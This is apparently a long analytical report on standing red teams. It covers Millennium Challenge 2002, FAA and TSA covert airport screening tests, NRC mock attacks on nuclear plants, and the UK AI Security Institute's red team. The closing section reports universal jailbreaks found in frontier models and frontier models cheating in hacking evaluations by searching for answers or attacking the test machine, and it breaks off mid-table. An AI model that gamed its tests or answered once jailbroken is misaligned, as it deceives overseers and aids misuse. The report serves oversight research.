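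How the exercise is graded depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. Van Riper was judging whether the game could test rapid decisive operations, and he said he could not assess the technical equipment. Kernan was proud of a communications system that let Blue's commander direct an assault from an aircraft while in touch with more than 400 planners and commanders, with a break of about 15 minutes when he transferred to a ship. What exercise control did to Red's air defences does not make that result less believable, but it does weaken any claim that the commander's plan would have beaten a capable enemy.

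Less serious problems can also add up. Van Riper considered the surrender on the islands a moderate problem by itself, but the scripting as a whole a very significant one. He concluded that the organisers could present the game only as a training exercise that had perhaps helped to develop some procedures.

### Who ran the test, and who could read the criticism

Anderson and Dilegge blame the structure of the game more than any single ruling. They argue that the people who had written the concepts oversaw Blue, Red and exercise control, and then analysed the results. Other sources support much of this. Cash told reporters that his directorate had developed the concepts and designed the experiment, and Gallup and colleagues write that the same directorate ran the Red cell.

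Cash insisted he wanted his concepts to fail so he could document why and fix them. There is no reason to doubt him, and he spoke frankly about the failure of operational net assessment. But an experimenter who wants a concept to fail should be pleased when the enemy finds a way to beat it, and should let the enemy try again. An experiment fails "only if nothing is learned", as the Defense Science Board wrote in a 2003 review that Joint Forces Command itself had requested.

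According to Anderson and Dilegge, independent analysts had recommended dropping the concepts after earlier, smaller tests, and the command replaced the analysts. They also write that exercise control restored Blue's forces several times, each time taking capabilities away from Red, and that the analysis did not record the earlier results, although exercise control had promised it would. The official report does mention the loss of the carrier group, which Jones says it rates as "moderately unsuccessful".

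A permanent red team might not have fared any better. Van Riper was skilled and had played the enemy for the same command before, but he could not stop the exercise director from giving orders to the red team's staff, or get his version of events into the official analysis. A permanent team that answered to the same directorate would have had the same problem.

Van Riper made the gist of his complaint public almost as soon as the game ended, by giving it to Army Times. The supporting detail was in his report, which he had classified as secret. He thought the command could easily remove the sensitive parts, but Kernan said in September 2002 that he had to brief the defence secretary before releasing anything. Jones asked for the report in 2013. Five government bodies reviewed it, and the Pentagon released part of it 11 years after the request (National Security Archive, 2024). Joint Forces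 Command had closed long before then. Van Riper told Jones that officials "could have declassified it the next day" with the same passages blacked out.

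## Covert testing of airport security before and after 2001

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) kept a permanent red team from the early 1990s until September 2001. Its mock attacks were unscripted, unlike those in the Millennium Challenge exercise, and most of them succeeded. But FAA managers did not have to act on the team's reports, and the tests brought no lasting improvement in airport screening. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which Congress created after the 11 September attacks, has run its own covert tests since 2002. Auditors have since counted how many of the findings TSA acted on.

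### The FAA's red team and its results

The team grew out of the bombing of Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988. A presidential commission told the FAA in 1990 to improve how it tested security systems, and a 1996 law required periodic unannounced inspections. The team's agents tried to get simulated weapons and bombs past security at major airports in the United States and abroad. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2003), which handles disclosures by federal whistleblowers, called them an "elite group" but did not say how many there were.

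Most of the detailed results come from *Statement of Bogdan Dzakovic to the National Commission on Terrorist Attacks* (2003), his testimony to the commission that investigated the 2001 attacks. Dzakovic became one of the team's leaders in 1995.

| When | What the team tested | Result | What the FAA did, according to Dzakovic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several years before 2001 | Guns at checkpoints nationwide | Over two-thirds got through | Stopped testing with guns |
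| 1996 | Checked baggage at a European airport | All 31 simulated bombs got aboard American airliners | Never retested, and barred such tests at foreign airports |
| 1997–98 | A crowded American airport | Security failed every test | Told him to stop testing there and write no report |
| 1998 | Access control at an American airport | About 85 per cent of attempts succeeded | Never retested access control there or elsewhere |
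| By August 1999 | Bomb-detection machines at American airports | Poor | Ordered the team to warn local FAA offices before tests |
| 2000–01 | Another European airport | As bad as in 1996 | Did not correct the problems |

The FAA's local offices also tested checkpoints. Dzakovic said that where a local office reported that screeners caught 90 per cent of test objects, the red team would find that they caught about 10 per cent. At one airport, the red team found that they caught about 3 per cent.

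After the team was ordered to warn local offices, screeners at both airports on its next two missions caught everything. Dzakovic then stopped giving notice, and detection rates fell back to their usual low level. This is his own account and includes only two missions with notice, but such a large swing suggests that the warnings reached the screeners.

Press reports give similar figures. A Salon article (2004) about Steve Elson, another former member, reported that the team got suspicious objects through undetected nine times in ten. The Village Voice reported 446 successes in 450 attempts at San Francisco, a figure that does not appear in Dzakovic's testimony. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the team had reported "high rates of test failure" throughout its existence.

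### What the investigators upheld

Dzakovic says he tried for years to get someone to act. He wrote to the head of the FAA in 1998 and got no reply. He and Elson then went to the Transportation Department's inspector general, GAO and the offices of several members of Congress. GAO's staff were worried but said they had no power to make the FAA do anything.

About a month after the 2001 attacks, Dzakovic filed a disclosure with the Office of Special Counsel, alleging that FAA officials had covered up findings that reflected badly on the airlines. On 5 February 2002, according to his statement in *The Paul Revere Forum*, the office ordered the transportation secretary to investigate. The secretary passed the job to the same inspector general's office that Dzakovic had already approached without success.

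The Office of Special Counsel announced the outcome in March 2003. The inspector general had not substantiated a deliberate cover-up or the suppression of bad results, but he had found that the FAA had no standard procedures for running the tests or making sure that anyone corrected the failures. Special Counsel Elaine Kaplan concluded that this confirmed "the crux" of the complaint, that gross mismanagement of the team had created a substantial and specific danger to public safety.

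Dzakovic thought the inspector general had been far too lenient. He said that investigators had seized the team's files without explaining what they did with them, had left out the documents he supplied and had never interviewed many of his witnesses. But even the inspector general's milder verdict is damning, because managers have little need to hide a report if nobody can make them respond to it.

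The FAA team had most of the advantages people expect from a permanent adversary unit. It was skilled, it attacked the same kind of target for years, and for much of that time it could surprise the defenders. Dzakovic's boss reported to the FAA's head of security, who reported to the head of the agency, so bad news had to pass through few people to reach the top. These advantages had little effect because the FAA owned the reports and nobody had to respond to them.

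Dzakovic also blamed the FAA's inaction for the attacks of 2001, but that claim is harder to establish. The Village Voice reported that the hijackers used items passengers could legally carry. If so, better detection of forbidden items might not have stopped them.

Admiral James Loy, who ran TSA, promised an end to reports "that were never acted upon". Kaplan was not entirely satisfied, because Loy had not addressed what had happened to the officials who mismanaged the team, and she could not see why TSA had given Dzakovic no part in its new testing programme. Loy said Dzakovic's new post made full use of his experience, but Dzakovic said he had spent most of 2002 punching holes in paper and assembling binders for new employees.

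### TSA tests its own screeners

The FAA had regulated screeners who worked for private companies. TSA employed most screeners itself, so its testers were examining their own agency's work. TSA's Office of Inspection began covert tests in September 2002. The office based its methods on the FAA red team's but made the tests harder. Team leaders usually had a background in law enforcement, but the testers often included analysts and administrative staff.

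By June 2007 the office had carried out more than 20,000 tests, covering every commercial airport that TSA regulated. GAO's *Transportation Security* (2008) examined what happened to the findings. Between March 2003 and June 2007 the testers made 43 recommendations to the Office of Security Operations, which ran the screening. That office acted on 25. For the other 18, it did nothing or took steps whose relevance was unclear to GAO.

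This was better than the FAA's record, but neither office ran follow-up tests to check whether the changes had worked. Dzakovic had also complained about this at the FAA. GAO accepted that TSA might have good reasons to reject some recommendations, such as cost or passenger delays. But Security Operations did not systematically record its reasons, so nobody could tell whether it had considered and rejected a recommendation or neglected it.

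Covert tests also depend on the operations office keeping them secret. In 2006 a message sent over a TSA network described covert testers and their methods. The testers worked for the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), TSA's parent department. According to Defense Daily, the head of Security Operations had not approved the message and tried to recall it within 14 minutes, but he never told the inspector general about it.

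DHS OIG (2009), the inspector general's report on the episode, concluded that TSA had compromised the tests and made no effort to report it. Failing to report the message may have done more damage than sending it, because an inspector general who doesn't know about a leak has no reason to change the testers or discount the affected results, and may credit the screeners with vigilance they never showed. The report recommended that only the airport police and TSA's director at each airport get advance notice of tests.

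### The 2015 tests and what changed

In 2015 news outlets reported that the DHS inspector general's testers had got through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The figure came from a leak, and the official results are classified. Defense Daily reported that the inspector general, John Roth, told a House subcommittee the outcome "was not a surprise" to his office or to TSA, whose internal tests had shown much the same. TSA's standing testers had already found the problem, so the inspector general's tests probably mattered more for the outside pressure they created than for anything new they revealed.

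TSA overhauled its covert testing in 2016. According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), the Office of Inspection recruited statisticians and engineers and began choosing airports at random so that results would apply to airports nationwide. Because word of a test spread quickly, the office told the local director only just beforehand, tested several checkpoints at once and left after the first round. Testers also had to wait before returning to an airport. Some had previously visited the same airports so often that screeners might have recognised them, which is a risk for any permanent adversary unit.

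Covert tests also changed the screening itself. In early 2016 TSA officials analysed results from several testing programmes, including the inspector general's. They then tried new procedures in which passengers put electronics larger than a phone in separate bins to make the X-ray image clearer. Detection improved in the trial, and TSA adopted the procedures. This is the clearest public example of covert testing improving airport security.

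*Testimony of Deputy Assistant* (2019), from the DHS inspector general's office, describes further tests at 20 airports, which the office reported on in 2017. They again found weaknesses in equipment, procedures and screeners' performance. International Airport Review repeated a claim by an ABC News source that security had failed about 80 per cent of these tests. That rate is lower than the earlier 67 in 70 but may not show an improvement, because both figures were leaked and the two rounds may have differed in difficulty.

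### Airport staff got better results than headquarters

TSA had staff at each airport run the same tests as teams from headquarters, and GAO compared the two groups' results, using data from about 12,000 tests in fiscal 2017 and 3,600 in the first half of fiscal 2018. For checked baggage, the results were close. At checkpoints, screeners caught fewer items when headquarters ran the tests, and the gap exceeded TSA's own limit in all three six-month periods.

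GAO's auditors watched 22 of these tests and saw some of the reasons. At one airport the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint, as he routinely did. At another, a screener said colleagues often recognised the test bag because the testers always used the same one. Screeners passed every airport-run test the auditors watched, but failed many of those that headquarters ran. Dzakovic had described the same pattern at the FAA in his 2003 testimony.

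Every quarter, TSA reported the airport-run results, rather than the less flattering headquarters results, to the White House budget office as a measure of how well screeners performed. From fiscal 2018, it also judged local directors partly on how closely their results matched those of headquarters, which gave the directors a reason to test more honestly.

### Nine flaws and how long they stayed open

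In 2015 TSA set up a central process to handle security flaws, because its testers had lacked the authority to make other offices help fix them. The Office of Inspection submitted nine flaws it had found through covert tests. By September 2018 TSA had closed only one of them. That closure came two years after the flaw was submitted, and happened because the responsible part of TSA had changed its policy.

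The other eight flaws had been open for between four months and two and a half years. Five had an official in charge of fixing them, and work was under way on three of those five. The remaining three still had no one in charge after four, five and seven months. TSA told GAO that some solutions needed new technology, that changes of leadership had caused delays and that it had put temporary measures in place for some flaws. GAO found that the TSA office responsible for enforcing deadlines had not set any and had no established method for monitoring progress.

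As of June 2019, TSA had still not closed any of the nine vulnerabilities through the new process, according to GAO (2019). At a hearing that month, the committee's chairman complained that urgent warnings had been "languishing for years" (U.S. House of Representatives).

TSA then began requiring an executive committee to name someone to lead the repair of each flaw within 60 days. TSA reviews progress every quarter and refers missed deadlines to a group that includes the head of the agency. In March 2020 it also introduced new tests with specially trained teams and standard test items, after concluding that neither the airport-run nor the headquarters-run results were reliable enough for national analysis.

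GAO has marked all nine of its 2019 recommendations as implemented. This confirms that TSA wrote the deadlines and set up the new tests, but it does not show how many of the nine flaws TSA eventually fixed.

### The shoe tests of 2025

On 8 July 2025 the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, let passengers keep their shoes on at checkpoints. Covert tests by the DHS inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, raised doubts about whether the scanners could handle the change. On 26 August Cuffari sent Noem an urgent letter about a finding that needed quick correction, according to Senator Tammy Duckworth's office in *Duckworth Demands DHS Rescind Noem's Reckless 'Shoes On' Airport Screening Policy*.

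DHS classified a key finding as top secret and allowed only 13 people to see it. CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, which draws on the inspector general's letters, reports that the 13 included three members of Congress but nobody from TSA's leadership. Cuffari wrote that the restriction had prevented him from discussing the substance of the audit with TSA since 18 September. He asked Noem to lift it but got no answer.

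This time the law required TSA to state, within 90 days of the final report's release in November, whether it agreed and what it would do. TSA missed the deadline of 30 January 2026. Noem had testified under oath that the department had carried out all the recommendations, but on 4 March Cuffari wrote that he had received no evidence of this. According to *DHS Watchdog Flags Security Gap After Noem Ended TSA Shoes-Off Rule*, on the news aggregator Particle.news, Noem and DHS deny suppressing the report and say they dealt with the weaknesses.

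It is unclear how much TSA's leaders knew. According to Duckworth's letter, the agency's acting head testified to having read the final report in November and agreed with it. That is hard to reconcile with Cuffari's account, unless the acting head saw a version without the secret finding.

Cuffari's testers were more independent than the FAA's red team because they did not work for the agency they tested. But they and TSA belonged to the same department, and its secretary could decide who read their results. The 90-day deadline did not help much, since missing it had no immediate consequence.

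The dispute was still going on in November 2026. Noem's successor, Markwayne Mullin, told a House hearing that the shoe policy had never put travellers at risk, as Price (2026) reported in *Mullin defends TSA shoes-on policy after congressman calls classified briefing 'very concerning'*. Duckworth had asked TSA to withdraw the policy until the inspector general had tested the corrections and confirmed they worked.

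## Mock attacks on nuclear power plants and the question of who employs the attackers

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tests the guards at commercial reactors by having a team of mock terrorists attack them. In the 1990s the attackers beat almost half the plants they tested, and the industry pressed the NRC to stop the tests. The attackers rarely win today, but since 2004 they have belonged to standing teams run by the industry, and a company that guarded about half the plants managed the first one. The better results could reflect better guards or easier tests.

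### How a mock attack works

The NRC calls these tests force-on-force inspections. The mock attackers may not exceed the "design basis threat", the NRC's description of the attack that a plant must be able to defeat. It covers the number of attackers and their training, weapons and tactics, but the details are secret. According to GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), the public version described several well-trained attackers with hand-carried weapons and help from an insider. Plants also had to prepare for vehicle bombs and attacks by water, but not for attacks from the air. In 2007 the NRC expanded the threat to include attackers who split into teams and enter at several points, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*.

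Each plant faces an inspection every three years, compared with every eight before the attacks of September 2001. According to an NRC background paper, inspectors first spend a week at the plant, where they study its defences and play out attacks on a tabletop. They choose a "target set", the group of equipment that attackers would have to disable to cause a radioactive release, and write the scenarios. The attackers turn these into detailed plans and rehearse them. Over the next two weeks, plant staff prepare the simulations and can challenge anything they think is unrealistic. The inspectors then return for the mock attacks.

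Both sides fire blanks and lasers, much as soldiers do at Fort Irwin. Serving special operations troops advise the attackers and independently assess their performance, according to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants*. Inspectors have traditionally called an exercise "effective" if the guards protected the target set and "ineffective" if the attackers disabled all of it. An exercise is "indeterminate" if something went wrong that left the outcome unclear.

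### The tests of the 1990s

By 1998 the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating. Lyman (2026) reports in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* that the mock attackers did enough simulated damage to cause a meltdown at 27 of the tested plants, or 47 per cent. He adds that the plants had strengthened their security before the tests. If his count is right, the common claim that about half the plants failed is correct. Lyman is a critic of the NRC who works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group.

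Lyman writes that the NRC supplied the attackers. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (2006) reports instead that the industry supplied them, and the inspector general's staff interviewed the officials involved. The attackers were guards from the plant under test, guards from other plants or police officers. Many of them had little reason to embarrass the plant and no special training in attacking one, but they won at nearly half the sites, probably partly because the NRC, not the plant, chose the scenarios.

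The industry pushed the NRC to end the programme, and the NRC did so in the summer of 1998. David Orrik, a former Navy SEAL who led the tests, filed a formal dissent that August, and several colleagues endorsed it. Senior managers refused to reverse the decision. The dissenters then went to the press, and the NRC had to bring the tests back.

The industry's lobbying group, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), proposed that plants run their own exercises while the NRC watched. Orrik called this "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping of whatever the industry decided it could afford". According to Lyman, the NRC was about to adopt the plan when the attacks of September 2001 made it politically impossible. In 2005 Congress required the NRC to conduct evaluations with force-on-force exercises at least every three years and to deal with any conflict of interest that could influence the results.

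### From plant guards to a standing force

After September 2001 the NRC suspended the tests and then piloted harder ones at 14 plants. Its staff found that the attackers did not always fight as well as a credible enemy would. GAO had recommended in 2003 that the NRC use attackers trained in terrorist tactics. Plant guards learn to defend a position, which takes different skills from attacking one.

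The industry wanted to keep the existing arrangement. NEI and company executives worried that a single team would improve with practice until it was more dangerous than the design basis threat. The concern was reasonable, because that threat includes the attackers' level of training, and terrorists cannot practise on a series of nuclear plants. But real attackers could spend months studying one plant, while members of the new force, in its early years, did not learn which plant they would attack until they reached the city.

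In December 2003 the NRC's staff gave the commissioners five options, ranging from no change to a government force. The staff thought an NRC force would need 40 full-time employees and could not be ready by the October 2004 deadline. They recommended that the industry train a pool of guards to NRC standards. The guards would attack plants for two or three years, then go home and teach their colleagues what they had learned, as Topgun's graduates did in their squadrons. The commissioners agreed, but told the staff to be ready to hire a government force if the industry's pool disappointed them.

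The staff's paper did not mention that the Department of Energy, which runs similar exercises at its nuclear weapons sites, had offered in June 2003 to supply a permanent adversary force. An NRC official said he had told the commissioners that the department could provide attackers, but had not told them that it had made a written offer. The chairman and two commissioners did not recall hearing of the offer. The NRC Office of the Inspector General judged the offer viable and said the paper should have included it.

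### A guard company supplies the attackers

In June 2004 NEI chose Wackenhut from two bidders to run the new Composite Adversary Force under a three-year contract. Wackenhut already guarded about half the country's nuclear plants. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) wrote to the NRC's chairman that it was "shocked", because it had expected the NRC to develop its own teams. Critics feared that the attackers could deliberately lose at plants where their colleagues stood guard. An NRC manager also wondered whether they would attack more aggressively at plants guarded by Wackenhut's competitors.

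The official who drew up the options said he had pictured NEI managing guards on loan from across the industry and had never imagined it would give the job to a security firm. The Energy Department would probably have used a Wackenhut company too, but one that didn't guard nuclear power plants.

Wackenhut replied that people would have suspected any guard company that won the contract, and that NRC staff controlled and judged the exercises. One commissioner said the old system had been worse, because plants could use their own guards as attackers. He was right about the old system, but its flaws did not mean that the attackers had to work for a guard company.

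NEI and Wackenhut promised that the attackers' manager would report to Wackenhut's chief executive instead of the head of its nuclear guard division. They also promised that nobody would attack the plant where they normally worked, and that the force would recruit from other companies, whose guards came to make up about a third of it. NRC contractors also followed the attackers during exercises. Inspectors knew how long each guard should take to reach a position, so an unusual response could alert them to a leak.

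The NRC Office of the Inspector General considered these steps reasonable but said they could not guarantee that the two sides of Wackenhut stayed separate. The promises were voluntary and the NRC could not enforce them. NEI had to take the chief executive's word about who reported to whom. In March 2006 the attackers' manager moved to an operations job elsewhere in the company. Investigators watched exercises at three plants and saw no sign of cheating. This is somewhat reassuring, but an observer would find it hard to tell an attacker who was holding back slightly from one who was performing poorly.

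GAO described the new attackers as a professional team and said the NRC had significantly improved its tests. GAO auditors observed three inspections at two sites. In one inspection, the plant's ability to defend itself was "at best questionable", so the new force was evidently able to challenge a plant's defenses.

NEI still manages the Composite Adversary Force. In 2019 the commissioners allowed plant owners to set up additional forces if NRC staff approved them, and two owners, Entergy and NextEra, now jointly manage a second team. Critics had objected to a guard contractor managing the attackers, but plant owners manage this team themselves.

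### What ten weeks' notice gives away

The NRC tells each plant the date of its exercise ten weeks in advance for safety and logistical reasons. Only the targets and the plan of attack are supposed to stay secret. The advance notice is part of the exercise's design, whereas FAA managers spoiled their red team's surprise by ordering it to warn local offices.

A few people at the plant see the plan for the mock attack in advance because they have to prepare the exercise, and they sign an agreement not to tell anyone else. The NRC (2013) had written in a blog post that only the attackers and the inspection team knew the plan. During one inspection, GAO saw a lapse in secrecy that may have helped the guards.

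The test dates may also have leaked. The NRC gave two of its contractors the schedule for the next three years, though they did not need to know it so early. An employee of a plant owner, who was on loan to NEI, may have told the owner when one of its plants would be tested.

With ten weeks to prepare, a plant can repair its sensors, drill its guards and make sure key staff will be present. The exercise therefore tests the plant's defenses at their best, whereas real attackers would probably choose a worse moment. The NRC's routine inspections give a better picture of ordinary days, and GAO reports that one such inspection found faulty detection equipment.

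### Good guards or limited attackers?

The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program* for 2024 counts 38 exercises in 19 inspections, including one exercise at a nuclear fuel facility. Guards were rated effective in 34 exercises (89 per cent), four exercises were indeterminate and none was ineffective. Lyman estimates that about 5 to 10 per cent of plants have failed each year since Congress passed the 2005 law. At that rate, 19 inspections would produce one or two failures, so a year with none is unsurprising.

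There is good evidence that the guards have improved. The industry spent more than $1.2 billion on security between the 2001 attacks and 2006. Plants failed the tests less often even though the NRC had added attackers and brought in a better-trained force. Plants also prepared for the tests of the 1990s, so advance notice does not explain the change. Even Lyman says plant security has improved significantly.

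But the attackers were weaker than the NRC's own analysts had recommended. When the NRC revised the design basis threat in 2003, its analysts used intelligence about terrorist attacks around the world to draw up a list of weapons. After the industry objected, the analysts dropped some of them. NRC officials told GAO that the analysts did this because of further analysis, not the objections. The commissioners then removed two more weapons that the analysts thought terrorists could plausibly use against a plant. They also reduced the weight of equipment and explosives that each attacker could carry.

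The commissioners argued that a private guard force cannot reasonably be expected to stop every kind of attack. GAO accepted that the commissioners could consider this, but complained that they had no written criteria for what was reasonable. The limit is a defensible way to divide the work between companies and the government, but it means that a plant can pass every exercise and still be unable to stop an attack that the NRC's analysts consider plausible.

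A high pass rate can't show how well the guards would do against attackers stronger than the design basis threat, because the exercises stay within that limit. By 2006 the NRC had approved a harder test, in which a plant that clearly won its first two mock attacks could volunteer to face a third that exceeded the limit. Making the attackers gradually stronger until they won would show how much margin a plant had. Since the harder test was voluntary and open only to plants that had done well, it would reveal little about the weakest ones.

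### Handing the exercises to the plants

The NRC cut the number of exercises it runs per inspection from three to two in 2014, and to one in January 2026. Under the second cut, which the commissioners approved in May 2024, inspectors also observe an exercise that the plant runs itself. In July 2025, two months after a presidential order to reform the NRC, NEI asked the agency to stop running exercises at operating plants altogether.

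The NRC's staff did not go that far. Their *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) proposes going back to two exercises but letting plants write the scenarios. The NRC would choose the targets and approve the scenarios. It would also stop labelling exercises effective or ineffective, and stop issuing a formal finding when the guards lost.

The same paper announced new limits on the attackers. The industry would draft a scoring system that capped how many elements of the design basis threat the attackers could combine in one scenario. The NRC would also stop staging some tactics that are hard to simulate fairly, such as entering through narrow, unattended openings, and would assess them in other ways. The staff acknowledged that people might think the exercises no longer tested the full threat.

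In early April 2026 the commissioners approved the new scenarios and the end of the labels, but kept to one exercise. In the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), they also ordered a bigger change that the staff had not proposed. After the current three-year cycle ends in 2028, the plant will conduct the exercise and inspectors will only observe. The table shows how control has shifted.

| Period | Who supplies the attackers | Who writes the scenario | What the NRC does |
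|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–2001 | The plant, other plants or the police | The NRC | Runs the exercises |
| 2004–25 | Standing industry forces | The NRC | Runs the exercises |
| 2026–28 | Standing industry forces | The plant, if it wishes, with NRC approval | Runs one exercise and observes another |
| After 2028 | Not yet settled | The plant, with a target the NRC picks | Observes one exercise |

Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, defended the changes in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). He said that plants "know their facilities better than we do" and could make the scenarios more realistic, and that dropping the labels would get both sides to think about what they could learn instead of who won. According to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026), the new security inspections as a whole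 will need about half the resources.

Groom's argument about learning is reasonable for training, and the Army's centres also exist mainly to teach. But the NRC has to find out whether a plant can protect its reactor, and staff who write their own plant's test can avoid its weak points without meaning to cheat. The NRC lists three protections against conflicts of interest in the exercises it runs: an independent adversary force, standard laser equipment and scenarios that its own inspectors write. It uses none of them when it observes a plant's own exercise.

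Lyman calls the change legally dubious. The 2005 law says that the NRC "shall conduct" the security evaluations, and it is debatable whether watching a plant test itself meets that requirement.

The commissioners told the staff to adjust their oversight promptly if plants' performance declined significantly. But without the labels, the annual report to Congress will no longer include the number of exercises the guards won or lost, so a decline will be harder for outsiders to see. The staff have until June 2028 to present a plan for the handover.

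## The UK AI Security Institute's standing red team

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a permanent red team that attacks the most capable AI models, sometimes before their public release. It is the closest thing frontier AI has to a permanent adversary unit. The team has repeatedly found ways around models' safeguards, and OpenAI has changed its systems in response. But AISI can test a company's unreleased models only if the company agrees, whereas American law requires nuclear plants to undergo mock attacks.

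### A government team that works by consent

The British government founded the institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to Dunton's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (2026). By May 2024 it had more than 30 researchers and had announced an office in San Francisco, according to AISI's *Fourth progress report*. Its recruits included senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. AISI calls itself "a startup in government" and describes its funding and computing resources as "substantial", without giving a sum.

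AISI lists 13 public posts by its Red Team, one group within the institute, between February 2025 and September 2026. The team's targets changed over that period. Most of the 2025 posts deal with people who misuse or tamper with models, while four of the six from 2026 deal with harmful things models do when no malicious user is involved. The Army's training centre in California was much slower to update the enemy it simulates.

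AISI's access to unreleased models depends on agreements with the companies. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. By early 2024 it was testing models before their release, according to its index of its work. It signed a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and in May 2026 it agreed to work with Microsoft on testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

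### How long a jailbreak takes

To test safeguards, the team poses as an attacker and tries to get answers that the company's policies forbid. It looks for universal jailbreaks. The answers they produce must be nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards, because a jailbreak that ruins the answers is of little use to a criminal. The team records how long an expert takes to find such a jailbreak.

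AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of testing. The team found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it tested. The report's best-known comparison is between two unnamed models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to get the older model to help with biological misuse and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, with the newer one.

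Later results name the models but concern hacking rather than biology. In spring 2026 the team took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. That summer, OpenAI reported in the system card for GPT-5.6, its published account of the model's tests and risks, that AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing.

| Model | Type of misuse | Expert time | Conditions |
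|---|---|---|---|
| Older unnamed model, 2024–25 | Biological | 10 minutes | A publicly known flaw was enough |
| Newer unnamed model, six months later | Biological | Over 7 hours | The team had to develop a new jailbreak |
| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | Hacking | 6 hours | The jailbreak worked on every malicious request that OpenAI supplied |
| GPT-5.6, summer 2026 | Hacking | Often "within hours" | Several rounds, with inside information about the safeguards |

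For GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed the team the exact wording of its policies and the reasoning of the automated monitor that checks answers. The team could also immediately see how the filters had classified each attempt. Ordinary attackers get none of this, so the GPT-5.6 result does not show how long a criminal would need.

### Stronger safeguards or stronger attackers?

The forty-fold difference in attack time is good evidence that the newer, unnamed model was harder to break. The attackers broke the older one in ten minutes using a publicly known flaw, so their speed had little to do with skill. Any improvement in the team between the two tests should have shortened the second attack.

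The comparison is weaker evidence that safeguards in general were improving, because it covers only two models and AISI does not say whether the same company made both. If different companies made them, the gap may show that one took more care. AISI found that some very recent models still fell to basic, widely available jailbreaks, while others took specialists many hours to break. It attributes these differences mainly to how much effort and money companies put into their defences. In a public competition, models' general ability explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well they resisted attack.

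AISI usually finds it much easier to jailbreak a model for other purposes than for biological misuse, which companies defend most heavily. The six hours for GPT-5.5's hacking jailbreak may therefore reflect better safeguards than seven hours would for a biological one, so the shorter time doesn't show that progress had stopped.

The attackers have also improved. In February 2026 the Red Team announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The count of expert hours excludes automated work, so it could stay level even if the safeguards became much stronger. The loss of skilled attackers from the Pentagon's red teams could have the opposite effect, making defenses look stronger than they are.

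Companies can hold the attacks constant by trying old jailbreaks on new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, released in September 2026, refused a fixed set of jailbreak prompts more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6. Such comparisons can overstate the newer model's improvement. OpenAI built the set from attacks designed to break its earlier models, so those models were bound to score badly.

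AISI could measure its own improvement by attacking an old model again with its original safeguards in place. If the team now needed one hour instead of seven, the difference would come from the attackers, since the system had not changed. Only a team that lasts for years could make this comparison, and it would need a company willing to keep the old system running.

The hours are also a poor measure of how much harm would follow. AISI warns that a model's compliance does not show whether its answers are correct or whether a novice could use them. It also expects a novice to take far longer to develop such an attack. But an attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can keep using it, and share it, until the company notices.

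### What the team keeps between tests

AISI has built software that it can reuse on each new model. In April 2024 it released Inspect, a free program for running tests on AI models, and it has since added tools for isolating dangerous tests, building hacking tasks and reading the records of what a model did. AISI says governments, companies and academics around the world use its tools.

AISI also reuses attacks. For its comparison of ability and robustness, it tested different models with attacks selected from a public competition. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reports in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that attacks which worked on more robust models were especially likely to work on weaker ones too, but the reverse was not true. This suggests that keeping the attacks that worked on robust models gives a team a head start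 on the next poorly defended one.

Familiarity with the companies also helps. OpenAI says that the private firms it hires repeatedly learn how its policies and safeguards work, so they do not start "from scratch" with each model. The same should apply to AISI's staff. A company may also be more willing to show a team it already knows how its safeguards work. These advantages are plausible, but nobody has published a test in which AISI and a newly assembled team attacked the same model under the same conditions.

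### Fixes before release

GPT-5.6 is the clearest case of a company changing a model's safeguards before general release because of AISI's findings. AISI reported jailbreaks, OpenAI altered the system, and AISI attacked it again. Some jailbreaks let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding software flaws and developing exploits for them, apparently without loss of skill. Before the launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported.

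The Pentagon's cyber testers call a similar cycle "find-fix-verify", but here AISI kept finding new jailbreaks when it retested. AISI expected further testing to find more like them, and OpenAI released the model anyway. OpenAI argues that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, so it aims to make attackers spend "considerable time and effort" finding them. It also watches for suspicious accounts and can ban them. The aim is reasonable, but a few hours of expert work is a small obstacle, even allowing for AISI's inside information.

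OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after AISI found the six-hour jailbreak, but a configuration problem stopped AISI from checking the final version, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI therefore could not confirm that OpenAI had fixed the flaw.

### Models that cheat in their tests

In July 2026 the Red Team reported that models were breaking the rules of its hacking tests. In these tests, AISI hides a short string of characters, called a flag, in a simulated computer system, and the model has to find it by hacking within a set scope. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that is out of scope or against the rules. Examples include searching the internet for the answer and attacking the computer that runs the test.

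Nobody had told the models to cheat, but all five did so in some runs. The Decoder gives the rates:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
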